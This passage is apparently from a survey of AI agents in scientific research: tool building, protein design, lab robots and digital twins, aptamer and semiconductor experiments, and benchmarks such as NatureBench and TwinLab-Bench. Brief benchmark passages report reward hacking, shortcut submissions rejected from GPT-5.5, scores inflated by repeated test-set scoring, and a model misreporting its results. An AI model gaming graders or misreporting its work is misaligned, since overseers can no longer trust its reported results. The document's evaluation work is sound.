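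ToolUniverse can also make new tools from written requests. It produces a specification and code, then tests and revises the code until it passes. Another component runs existing tools on test cases and corrects descriptions that do not match what the tools do. However, generated code and generated tests can contain the same mistake. For example, a tool that converts concentrations could use the wrong molecular mass and pass a test whose expected answer was calculated with the same wrong mass. Comparing the tool's output with published values would expose the error.

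Gao and colleagues connected ToolUniverse to Google's Gemini-CLI agent and asked for a safer and more effective alternative to lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. The agent identified the enzyme that lovastatin blocks, retrieved similar molecules from a chemical library, and ranked dozens of them with models that predict binding strength and absorption. One of its strong candidates was pravastatin, an existing drug with fewer off-target side effects. This result is encouraging, though pravastatin was probably in the model's training data. The agent also identified a molecule with better predicted properties, then found an existing patent on it for cardiovascular use. The demonstration did not include a laboratory test.

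### Software with only a graphical interface

Some scientific programs have only a graphical interface and no API. An agent can still operate them through computer use, in which the harness sends the model screenshots and carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model requests. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can work directly in specialist software this way to inspect data and explore results.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Owl·AuraID 1.0*, built an agent that works through the on-screen interfaces of programs that control microscopes, spectrometers and similar equipment. Many of these programs are proprietary, and writing a command interface for one takes more effort than an ordinary lab can spare and may be legally unclear. Operators also make decisions by eye, for example when a live image is slightly out of focus. The system stores two types of reusable skill: records of how an expert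 works through a program's screens, and scripts that analyse the resulting data. Deng and colleagues report that the system covers ten categories of instrument.

Commands may be more reliable and efficient than on-screen controls where the software is open and stable. Retrying is particularly difficult when the agent works through a screen. A click carries no identifier to mark it as a repeat, so if the program freezes after the agent presses "Start", a second press may begin a second scan. Before retrying, the agent should take a new picture of the screen and look for signs of a running scan, because a mistake can waste a sample or hours of instrument time.

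### Will stronger models still need specialist tools?

Corin Wagen, who works on simulation software for chemistry and materials science and admits to some bias, argues in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* that agents will use specialist tools indefinitely. The opposing view, which Wagen thinks people hold more often than they state, is that stronger models will make conventional simulation obsolete, either by writing their own scientific software or by reasoning from first principles without it. This view draws on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems built on human expertise.

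Wagen first argues that a good tool has expert decisions built in. To simulate a drug molecule attached to a protein, an agent has to add missing hydrogen atoms, choose equations for the forces between atoms, and decide how long the system should settle before measurements begin. Current models can often work this out, but doing so each time uses tokens and adds opportunities for error, and a workflow with many steps needs each one to work routinely.

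This argument does little to refute the idea that agents will write their own software, because an agent that writes a good simulation tool and saves it for later has the same advantage as one using a tool someone else wrote. It is a better argument against the idea that models will do without simulators.

The second argument is that simulators provide a check from outside the model. A model that works mainly with text may predict that a molecule fits into a pocket in a protein, and a docking program, which calculates how the molecule would sit there, can show that it is too big. The check is only as reliable as the simulator's assumptions, and Wagen concedes that docking is poor at predicting how strongly a molecule binds.

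Google's engineers keep their simulators for a related reason. The AI chips they are designing do not exist yet, so no language model can have read about their performance. *Coco* (Kushnir, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps to design these chips. The agent takes every number from a database of simulation runs and supplies the query that produced it, so an engineer can check it. In one analysis, it found that increasing a chip's on-board memory from 128 to 384 megabytes helped only certain AI models under a tight time limit, and explained why. The engineers sometimes find that a difference between two designs comes from an assumption in the simulator rather than from the hardware.

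Wagen also argues that, although Claude can predict some laboratory spectra about as accurately as two widely used chemistry programs, a small dedicated model is faster and cheaper. The last argument is that simulations can help with oversight, because a company that already runs the same ones on every molecule its chemists design can run them on an agent's molecules too and compare the results.

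OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) that its general models could design proteins with reasoning and code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) that, to design a protein that would attach to IL-7Rα, an immune receptor, the model first proposed how the two might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes.

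In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed shapes for minibinders, very small proteins that bind to a chosen spot on a larger one. According to *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026), one specialist model then chose the amino acids for each shape, and two others filtered the candidates. The protein company Onava tested 322 of the candidates, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. All five target proteins had at least one hit, but one had 18 and another had only one.

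The table compares OpenAI's general models with specialist ones. MotifBench measures how well a design preserves a required structural feature. The TM-score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely a predicted structure matches the real one.

| Task | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Minibinders that bound in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialist help) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
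| MotifBench | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Docking, PoseBusters test | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Structure from sequence, TM-score | 0.38 (best unreleased model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The 19% comes from RFdiffusion's original paper, so the comparison is rough. The 10.9% counts only designs that had passed the specialist filters, and the rate would probably have been lower without that filtering. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models did the easier task of redesigning the amino-acid sequences of existing structures, and 70% of the redesigned binding loops of small antibodies still bound their target. Binding is only a first step, and OpenAI published no measurements of how strongly the proteins bind or whether they do anything useful once attached.

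The docking score counts against Wagen's claim that models struggle with three-dimensional problems, though OpenAI notes that some scores may partly reflect memorization because the test structures were public. The last row supports Wagen, since the specialist model is the better choice for predicting a structure from a sequence. General models seem to be taking over some of the design work, while specialist models still do the prediction and filtering. The MotifBench result suggests that this division could change quickly, because the released GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion and the unreleased model scored well above it. The cost argument for specialist models would hold even if general models caught up on every task, at least for calculations that a lab repeats thousands of times.

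### The search for a CRISPR-like system

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. The agents had noticed an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses, as Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

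If all the agents ran throughout, they worked for about 20,000 hours in total, which would take a single agent more than two years of continuous work. At three requests per second, 950 agents sharing one account could each make a request only about every five minutes, so a search this large practically requires a local copy of the data. A search can show that a pattern recurs beside certain genes, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work. Their function was still unknown in early October.

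By then the discovery was in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

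If Anthropic is right, the Copenhagen conversations did not reach the agents by either route. Two groups searching the same public sequences can also find the same pattern independently. Independent discovery would rule out copying but not human guidance, because a biologist can steer a search without having seen anyone's unpublished work. A sentence in the instructions about which enzymes to look at could greatly narrow the search, and so could a person choosing which of many reported patterns to pursue. The agents' execution logs and a record of what people did with the results could show how much of the discovery was Claude's.

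### Experiments with human participants

Agents can also recruit people through online services. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that carried out three psychology studies with 288 participants. The system is from Explore Science, an Australian company where several of the researchers work.

The researchers gave the system established tests of how well people remember what they have just seen, rotate objects in their minds and form vivid mental images. A master agent coordinated others that proposed hypotheses, searched the literature and wrote an experimental plan as a preregistration, a public statement of a study's methods before it begins. The system then ran the experiment through an online platform, wrote its analysis code in sessions of more than eight hours, and drafted a paper. Each study took about 17 hours of processing and cost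 about $114, not counting about $4,500 in payments to participants, or roughly $16 per person.

Only the first study collected new data. The second and third reanalysed it, so the three are not independent experiments. The first tested whether people who remember visual details precisely are also good at mental rotation, and found no correlation, although both tests became harder in the expected way. The second found that people with vivid imagery were no more influenced than others by what they had seen on the previous trial. The third found almost no relationship between precise visual memory and broader spatial reasoning.

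The system attributed the first result to the "reliability paradox". A test can show a strong effect in nearly everyone and still be poor at telling people apart, because they all respond similarly. If two measures have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$, where 1 means no measurement error, the correlation one can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

With reliabilities of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.1, and a study of 288 people would miss it about 60% of the time. The explanation is therefore reasonable, but it also means the study may provide little evidence about whether the two abilities are related.

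Wehr and colleagues judge the system's reasoning and rigour comparable to those of experienced researchers, but note weaknesses in conceptual nuance and theoretical interpretation. The studies show that an agent can take an experiment on human participants from a hypothesis to a finished paper. But people had chosen the field and supplied tests that already worked, which removed much of the risk. In an experiment like this, a programming error found only after data collection could require spending another $4,500 and taking up the time of 288 more people.

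## Controlling laboratory instruments

An agent can search a database or recruit participants by sending text over the internet, but to mix two chemicals it needs a machine that carries out its text commands physically. In biology and chemistry, this machine is often a liquid handler, a robot that moves pipettes over a deck of plates, tubes and disposable tips.

Suppose a model writes these three lines for the OT-2, a liquid handler made by the company Opentrons, with a heater-shaker on its deck:

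```python
pipette.transfer(50, source["A1"], target["B3"])
heater_shaker.close_labware_latch()
heater_shaker.set_and_wait_for_temperature(75)
```

The robot's software breaks the first line into smaller steps. The robot picks up a tip, moves over well A1, descends, draws in 50 microlitres, travels to B3, dispenses and drops the tip in the waste. To find each well, the software reads a file that gives the plate's dimensions in millimetres, then converts the distances into motor turns. The model takes no part in this. If someone has left A1 empty, a robot that cannot sense liquid will go through the same motions and the program will end normally.

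### Coscientist

Coscientist, built around GPT-4 in 2023, was an early agent that controlled laboratory robots. Carnegie Mellon University was setting up a laboratory with $50 million of equipment that researchers would operate through code. One of Coscientist's creators told Scientific American that the idea came from a worry that the university's chemists and biologists might not want to use the laboratory.

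The agent had four commands: GOOGLE searched the web, PYTHON ran calculations in an isolated container, DOCUMENTATION searched equipment manuals, and EXPERIMENT sent a finished program to the instruments. The agent needed the manuals to use the heater-shaker, which came out after OpenAI had collected GPT-4's training data. The developers converted each section of the OT-2 manual into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When the model sent a query about heating, the software converted the query into a vector too and returned the sections with the closest vectors.

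In the main test, Coscientist had to carry out the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, two standard reactions that join carbon fragments. One plate held the starting materials, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent, and a second plate sat on the heater-shaker. The agent looked up the reactions online, chose the right starting materials for each, calculated the volumes and wrote a program. It used the wrong name for a heater-shaker method, so it searched the manual, corrected the mistake and ran the program successfully. Chemical analysis found signals of the expected product from each reaction.

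A wrong method name produces an error message, but choosing the wrong base would not have produced one. Coscientist chose suitable reagents here. People moved the plates by hand but made no decisions during the experiment.

Coscientist needed more help with another task, in which three wells contained red, yellow and blue liquid and it had to identify the colour in each well from its absorbance. It wrote code to find the wavelength that each liquid absorbed most, but solved the problem only after a prompt told it to think about how colours absorb light.

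Coscientist also wrote a program for Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote customers and has its own programming language. GPT-4 needed the documentation to write in this language. The program analysed a caffeine sample by liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture by pushing it through a packed column. The laboratory's own software chose the column and the solvents. The program ran, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the caffeine. No automatic check stopped the run, and the bubble was found only in the results.

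### The Model Hardware Standard

Each new instrument has its own manual and set of commands. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a common way for agents to operate physical devices. Anthropic developed it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in the United States, and opened it to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. Anthropic says that connecting a laboratory's devices usually takes weeks or months, and that MHS cuts this to hours or minutes.

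An MHS driver's basic commands are read commands, which get a value such as the current temperature, and write commands, which set one. The driver also holds plain-language notes on details that may not be clear from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users can write the notes themselves or have an agent interview them about their equipment. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply.

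Suppose a heating block holds plastic plates that warp above 100 degrees. If the scientist sets a limit of 95 and the agent writes a command for 120, the driver rejects it, even if the model has ignored a note about the plates. But a limit on one device cannot prevent every accident. A robot arm and a plate reader may each stay within their limits while the arm pushes a plate against the reader's closed door. The driver would also accept a command for 90 degrees, which is within the limit but would destroy most enzymes.

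Agents can send these commands through MCP, a command line or code. Code suits jobs that last for hours or that need faster reactions than a model can manage. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see where the beam moved, and repeated this to learn how the adjustments worked. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command, without the model reasoning at each step.

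MHS does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface. An agent still has to operate those instruments by clicking through the manufacturer's software, as Deng and colleagues' system does.

### What the first users reported

Anthropic's announcement summarises six early projects. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent tested the effects of different doses about three times faster than before. It coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces. At Janelia, Virginie Ruetten used MHS to unify control of a microscopy rig that had required seven vendors' programs. Zihao Song, a PhD student at the University of Washington, had an agent supervise qPCR, which copies a stretch of DNA through cycles of heating and cooling. The agent monitored the curves and stopped the process at the right moment. Much of the benefit probably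 comes from getting the machines to work together, which conventional software could also do if someone took the time to write it.

QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, reported the most precise result. Its lasers must stay at, or "lock" to, an exact frequency. An agent developed a controller that recovers a lost lock 99.3% of the time without human help. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or the recovery rate before the agent's work. The true failure rate could plausibly be nearly 4% if the figure came from 142 recoveries in 143 attempts, but is unlikely to be above about 1.4% if it came from 993 in 1,000. Without the earlier rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much the agent improved recovery.

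Researchers at Genentech, a biotechnology company, had more trouble when they used MHS to automate the BCA assay, a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. Some samples foamed, which caused errors, and the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the errors were physical failures and not software bugs.

An agent can easily mistake foam for a software fault because foam and a faulty driver can both reach the model as an error message or a strange number, and the usual response to an error is to edit the program. Editing the program could help, for example by making the pipette mix more gently, but only if the agent has realised that the problem is foam. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, since the model learns about the physical world through text and images.

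### Checking a protocol before the robot moves

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that checks each part of a protocol in simulation before the robot runs it. VERID keeps a digital twin of the bench, a continuously updated model of the location of every plate and tip and the contents and liquid level of each container.

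When an agent submits part of a protocol, VERID copies the twin and runs the commands on the copy. The simulation subtracts each transferred volume from the source well and adds it to the destination well, counts the tips, checks whether objects would collide, and skips waiting times. It rejects a protocol that would pipette into a plate with its lid on, draw air from an empty well, or run out of tips. If the protocol passes and the agent sends it to the robot, VERID checks it again against the current state of the bench.

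The twin also persists from one program to the next. Suppose a well held 200 microlitres yesterday and a run removed 150. A new script that takes 100 microlitres would pass a simulation that assumes a full well, but VERID would reject it.

In one test, the agent (a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon) planned to lower all eight of the robot's pipettes into a trough of dye at once. VERID rejected the move because eight tips take up at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The agent immediately changed its plan to mix the dye with seven pipettes, which need 63 mm, and then take samples with all eight in two groups of four.

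Later in the same task, communication failed while the robot was working on the fourth of four dyes. The twin had recorded which steps were complete, so the agent could resume without repeating the first three dyes.

In *CLAIRify*, a model writes programs in a specialised chemistry language and receives a verifier's error messages over repeated attempts (*When the World Is the Test Suite*, 2026). In *PRISM* (Hsu and colleagues, 2026), agents collect procedures from the web, criticise and revise them, and translate them into commands for several robots. The commands are tested in a digital twin.

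A protocol can pass all these checks and still be biologically unsound. *AEGIS* (2026) addresses this by combining a language model with a database of rules for particular assays. In PCR, for example, the robot must change tips between a sample that contains DNA and the control that should contain none, because even a trace would spoil the control. In a serial dilution, it must mix the liquid after every step. AEGIS also monitors the pipette's path during the run.

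*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols into Robotic Laboratory* (2026) uses a second language model to check whether the first has converted volumes, durations and temperatures correctly. The two models are different because a model that checks its own work may misread the protocol the same way twice.

The table lists some invented mistakes and a check that could catch each one.

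| Mistake | Check |
|---|---|
| The program uses a command that does not exist | Verifier (CLAIRify) |
| The program sets a heater to 300 degrees | Driver limit (MHS) |
| The pipette descends onto a closed lid | Digital twin (VERID) |
| A used tip carries DNA into the control | Assay rules (AEGIS) |
| "5 microlitres" in the instructions becomes 50 | Second language model |
| The sample foams | None of these before the run |

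### Faults that the simulation missed

VERID's simulation tracks volumes and positions, but it does not model everything that liquids do. Delley and colleagues found this out when they asked an agent to dilute four food colourings with water in 11 steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. For three of the dyes, each step reduced it only by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. Over 11 steps, a factor of 1.45 dilutes a dye only about 60 times, whereas a factor of 2 dilutes it about 2,000 times.

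The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A human operator then watched a side-view video of the wells and found two causes. The pipette tips were at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye collected, so they carried about 69% of the dye to the next well instead of 50%. Some tips also pressed against the bottom, which partly blocked them. The agent rewrote the protocol to keep the tips 1.5 mm above the bottom and to mix the liquid vertically, and the average factors rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

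In the trough task, the agent's workaround caused a fault. Samples from pipette 8 absorbed 28% to 47% less light than the others, as if that pipette were drawing too little dye. The agent stopped and designed controls. When all eight tips were dry, the pipettes delivered nearly equal amounts. When pipettes 1 to 7 first mixed the trough, as in the original run, pipette 8 again gave a low reading. When the agent had pipettes 2 to 8 do the mixing instead, pipette 1 gave the low reading.

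The apparently faulty pipette had therefore been the accurate one. Mixing had left a film of concentrated dye inside the other tips, which washed into the wells and added 4.9 microlitres to the intended 12. Compared with those wells, a correct one appears low by

$$1 - \frac{12}{12 + 4.9} \approx 29\%.$$

The film also explained a second anomaly. A well with 24 microlitres of dye should be twice as concentrated as one with 12, but the ratio was

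$$\frac{24 + 4.9}{12 + 4.9} \approx 1.71,$$

which is 14.5% too low. Repeating the original experiment would have reproduced both errors, and an agent that trusted the majority might have "corrected" the only accurate pipette. The agent found the cause itself, while a person decided which of the protocol's limitations to accept and which to try to overcome.

A third test ran without supervision. Agents had to work out the proportions of dye in four unknown mixtures, using one plate, a limited number of tips and an overhead camera. A plate reader that the agents could not access provided the correct answers for scoring. One agent finished with an average penalty of 307, where zero is perfect, partly because it added concentrated dye that saturated the camera's red channel. It left notes on what it had learned, such as which small volumes the robot pipetted unreliably. A second agent received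 these notes, worked on a new set of mixtures and scored 58.

Notes did not help when agents had to commit to the entire experiment in advance. The penalty rose slightly, from 142 for the first agent to 162 for the second. Each score comes from a single run, so differences in mixture difficulty could explain part of the pattern. But it makes sense that an agent benefits from seeing some results before it uses up the plate.

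### An apparent success that controls exposed

In Google's companion study to the dye work, *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) had agents design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a protein. In each of three rounds, the agents proposed about 1,000 sequences. The laboratory mixed the DNA with magnetic beads coated in the target protein, pulled out the beads, and sequenced the strands that had stuck. A round took about ten days and cost about $3 per sequence.

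One target was myoglobin, a muscle protein with no natural site for binding DNA. In the first round, 20 of 196 new designs (10.2%) bound to it. In both rounds, the agents relied heavily on G-quadruplexes, compact folds rich in the DNA base guanine. The designs improved on the simplest measure, the share of strands at least twice as common on the beads as in the original mixture, which rose from 6.5% to 12.4%.

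Control tests with other proteins and with bare beads showed that much of this improvement was false, because the agents had been getting better at designing DNA that sticks to things in general. Of the 89 binders in the comparison with other proteins, 72 were not specific to myoglobin. After correction, only 9 of 244 new designs (3.7%) counted as hits, a lower rate than in the first round.

An agent that analysed the sequencing data found that 97% of the unspecific binders were G-quadruplexes, whose negative charge made them stick indiscriminately. For the third round, the agents moved 72% of the designs to other shapes and subtracted the binding to bare beads. Of the 549 new designs, 184 (33.5%) were hits, and the share of binders specific to myoglobin rose from 19.1% to 72.4%. The agents made the diagnosis without human input, but it was possible only because the data included the controls.

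Computer predictions could not have replaced the experiment. Cutts and colleagues tried 12 scores from existing software on the third-round designs, and most did no better than chance at picking out the binders. The two useful scores measured only how well the DNA folds, not anything about the protein.

The hit rate for the second target, the blood-clotting protein thrombin, rose from zero to 42.1%. However, the strongest binders in individual tests were modified versions of published sequences, and the entirely new designs bound much more weakly. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026) also reports strong new binders for cancer targets. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google still has staff review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot.

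### Growing two-dimensional semiconductors

Some materials science experiments depend mainly on finding the right furnace settings. One is chemical vapour deposition, in which hot vapours react and leave a thin film on a surface. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Google's Co-Scientist, a team of Gemini agents, to design recipes for this process. The recipes produced single layers of three semiconductors, molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide, each on the first attempt.

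In *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, 孙 (2026) interviewed Haozhe Wang of Duke University, whose group worked with Google on these experiments. Wang's students had expected months more of trial and error. Published recipes often depend on a particular furnace, its modifications and its users' habits, so they may fail elsewhere. The team therefore gave the model the laboratory's own constraints along with the literature.

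Wang describes the work as a collaboration between people and AI, not a fully closed loop. TechFeed reports that people still loaded the samples by hand and that the quick recipes produced smaller, less uniform crystals than optimised recipes did. Schmidgall does not know whether the recipes will work in other laboratories.

Wenbin Kang of the City University of Hong Kong, who was not involved, told 孙 that conventional self-driving laboratories find good settings by running many experiments, whereas here the model drew on what it had already learned about the process. If the result holds up, Kang expects efficiency to improve by orders of magnitude. Three first-time successes are encouraging, but a method that works only half the time would produce three in a row one time in eight. Jiaheng Zhang of the National University of Singapore therefore wants to see a stable success rate, and tests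 with more materials and different equipment.

A harder project aimed to make an MXene, a type of layered material that usually contains a metal and carbon. Co-Scientist suggested replacing a dangerous ingredient with a more stable powder and generated more than 200 recipes. After about 25 experiments, the researchers saw a signal characteristic of the MXene. Schmidgall and colleagues report a layered structure with important similarities to the target MXene, but they have not yet confirmed how its atoms are arranged.

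### A yeast laboratory

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden combined language models and automated reasoning with Eve, a robot that Ross King's group originally built for drug discovery. Wik (2026) describes the result as a closed-loop laboratory for research on brewer's yeast in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. The laboratory follows the same general approach as King's earlier robot, Adam.

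The researchers supplied the yeast's genome, information about its metabolism and results from previous studies. The system then identified questions, recommended experiments to test them, evaluated the outcomes and used them to refine its hypotheses. King says that people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing the ethics. Wik doesn't say how many hypotheses were tested or confirmed, so the system's success rate is hard to compare with that of the aptamer agents.

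### Steering an X-ray experiment

Large research facilities have instruments with well-tested control software. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) connected a team of Claude Code agents to such software at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, an X-ray facility in New York State. The agents worked for more than 50 hours over three sessions, studying films in which tiny crystals arrange themselves in regular patterns. One scientist gave them high-level guidance.

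One agent operated the instrument, another analysed the X-ray patterns, and a third chose where to measure next. The agents interpreted the scientist's goals and set up an established scientific package for each task. These packages controlled the instrument, calculated positions and fitted peaks, rather than the language models.

The package that chose the positions used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the result at every unmeasured position $x$, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. One of its rules for picking the next position was to maximise

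$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted signal and $\sigma$ is its uncertainty. The weight $\kappa$ rewards unfamiliar places, as it rewards unfamiliar ideas in DeepScientist's formula.

The scientist could change the goal in ordinary language. In the first session, the team looked for where one kind of packing gave the strongest signal. In the second, it also traced the boundary of a distinct region, using a rule that favours uncertain positions where the predicted signal changes sharply. In the third, it mapped the directions of two packing patterns that often occurred within the same X-ray spot and found no consistent relationship between the directions.

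Luthra and colleagues kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and used an audit system to reconstruct who had proposed, decided and corrected what. About half of all decisions incorporated input from another participant, and between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant. Both figures can include exchanges between two agents, so they don't measure how much the scientist contributed.

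Language models did most of the classification for the audit, and people and another company's models labelled samples to check the findings. Between 61% and 67% of the messages involved interpretation or judgement, and the rest were routine, such as acknowledgements. Contributions about methods or science made up 46% of the total in the first session, when much of the work was setting up the system, and 56% to 61% in the later ones. Every contribution counts equally in these percentages, although one instruction to look for a boundary instead of a maximum could redirect hours of measurements.

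## How well agents carry out experiments when tested

Developers chose the problems for Coscientist's chemical reactions and Google's aptamers, and people were often ready to step in. A benchmark instead gives many agents the same tasks and scores them the same way. Its designers must choose the task, the environment and tools, the budget, and the grading method.

Suppose a benchmark tests whether an agent can predict how mutations affect a protein's resistance to heat. The task is a written brief with measurements for 5,000 mutations. The environment is a sandbox with Python and one graphics processor (GPU), and the time limit is four hours. The grader is a program that compares the agent's predictions for 1,000 other mutations with measurements the agent cannot see.

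### What each kind of grader can miss

A grading program is cheap to run and gives the same score every time, but it checks only the output, so an agent can get full marks without doing the task as intended (reward hacking). It also needs a correct answer to compare with, so it cannot grade judgments such as whether an odd result is worth following up.

A rubric is a list of conditions worth points, such as "repeats the measurement with a fresh sample". A language model usually checks the agent's report against the list. Rubrics allow credit for partial progress, but their writers have to foresee the good answers, and an agent that runs a clever control they didn't think of may lose points. The model doing the grading can also be wrong, as GPT-4 was when it preferred fluent but incorrect answers to ChemCrow's correct chemistry.

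Expert graders can notice faults that a rubric leaves out, but they are slow and expensive, so the tests they grade tend to be small. They can also judge only what they look at. CodeScientist's outside reviewers, for example, read only the papers, so they could not see faults in the code.

### Matching the results of published papers

In *NatureBench* (June 2026), Wang, Cheng and colleagues tested whether coding agents can match published machine-learning methods on scientific problems. They started with about 5,500 papers from ten Nature-family journals and kept those that had public data, claimed the best result so far, and used a measure that a program can calculate. After they removed faulty tasks, 90 remained, in fields from cell biology to physics. The agent receives the data and a description of the problem, but not the paper or its method. It has four hours, at most one GPU and no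 web search.

Each score is a relative gap,

$$g = d\,\frac{m - m^*}{|m^*|},$$

where $m$ is the agent's result and $m^*$ the published one. The factor $d$ is 1 if higher is better and −1 if lower is better. The agent matches the paper if $g$ is at least 0 and surpasses it if $g$ is above 0.1. Cutting a published error of 2.0 to 1.7 gives $g = 0.15$, which surpasses the paper. Raising a published accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 gives 0.05, which only matches it. An accuracy cannot exceed 1, so no agent can surpass a published accuracy above about 0.91, however good its method is.

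The table shows seven of the 12 models. The median gap is in percent of the published result.

| Model | Harness | Matched or surpassed (% of tasks) | Surpassed (% of tasks) | Median gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 47.8 | 17.8 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 44.4 | 14.4 | −5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 41.1 | 15.6 | −5.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 37.8 | 15.6 | −8.3 |
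| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code | 30.0 | 8.9 | −14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 26.7 | 4.4 | −24.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Claude Code | 13.3 | 1.1 | −40.1 |

The best model fell short of the published result on just over half the tasks, though often by very little. A language model checked every run for shortcuts, rejecting 13 of GPT-5.5's submissions and none of Opus 4.7's.

The design favours the agents in one respect, because they can submit predictions while working and receive exact scores on the same test data that decides their final result. The clock stops during scoring. An agent that tries many variants and keeps the one with the best test score can end up with an inflated result.

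The four-hour limit makes the tasks harder for the agents. In an analysis of ten of them, a shortage of time or computing power explained 24.4% of the failures, and a poor choice of method explained 45.1%. Even when Claude Opus 4.6 was given the paper and told to reproduce its method, it came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on only 30 of the 90 tasks.

In 45.5% of the cases where agents matched a paper's results, they had turned the problem into ordinary supervised prediction, in which a model learns from labelled examples. This was the most common route to success, while alternatives based on reasoning about the science accounted for 8.3%. *NatureBench* treats this as a sign that agents are not yet inventing scientific methods. That seems right, although it may not matter to a biologist who only needs accurate predictions. Agents matched the paper in 37.7% of runs when they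 used the same broad type of method as the paper, and in 29.6% when they used a different type.

### Designing experiments in a copied laboratory

All the data for those 90 tasks existed before the agents started. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026), a study from November, tested whether agents can decide which new measurements to make. Its 52 tasks come from real research records, such as an open laboratory notebook or a paper with its raw data. In each task, the agent receives what the laboratory knew at some point in its work and must find out what the laboratory learned later.

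In one task, a test for sugar in oysters reads about 30% too low. The agent describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a second agent stands in for the laboratory and returns the result. Every request uses part of a budget, counted in units such as days or wells. For most tasks, the budget is one to three times what an expert's approach requires, and scarce samples can run out.

The stand-in has the laboratory's full records and looks up the result if the laboratory has already done the experiment. Otherwise, it runs a program fitted to the laboratory's data, which covers only settings close to the recorded ones. When Wan and Zhu replayed requests with known answers, a language model's answers differed from the record 41% of the time when it had only the task description and 14% of the time when it could read the raw records. The stand-in's answers, produced with its tools, differed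 2% of the time. Wan and Zhu also hid some recorded results and had the programs predict them. The median error was 0.74% for settings between known ones and 2.47% for settings outside their range.

Each task has a few core conditions, and a report that misses any of them scores zero. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45.0 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 40.2, and the other 11 models scored between 5.4 and 31.7. Because of the zeros, an average of 45 does not mean that a typical report was 45% right. The tasks are solvable, since replaying an expert's route from the records scored 97.8.

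The agents did not simply remember the answers. With no budget for experiments, Opus 5.5 passed none of the tasks. Wan and Zhu also changed the hidden cause of a problem without changing the agent's starting documents. In eight of the ten cases that could be judged, the agent's conclusion changed to fit the new cause.

Opus 5.5 scored zero on 16 runs that required experiments, and in seven of them it accepted an explanation without testing it against the alternatives. In the oyster task, it ruled out the pipettes after checking them with water, but never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which was delivering only about 70% of the sample. A larger budget would rarely have helped. Only eight of 21 failed runs had used at least 90% of the budget, and doubling it turned just two failures into passes.

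A good plan was not a reliable sign of a good experiment. Before each run, Opus 5.5 wrote down what it intended to do. It earned 87% of the available points on decisions it had planned in full, but still earned 62% on decisions the plan never mentioned. In 11 cases it lost points on a fully planned decision, and in nine of those it had carried out the plan but misread or misreported the results.

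The benchmark does not test the physical handling of equipment, so its scores do not cover some problems that agents will face in real laboratories. A problem like the film of dye inside Google's pipette tips can appear in a task only if the original laboratory recorded it.

### Repeating machine-learning research

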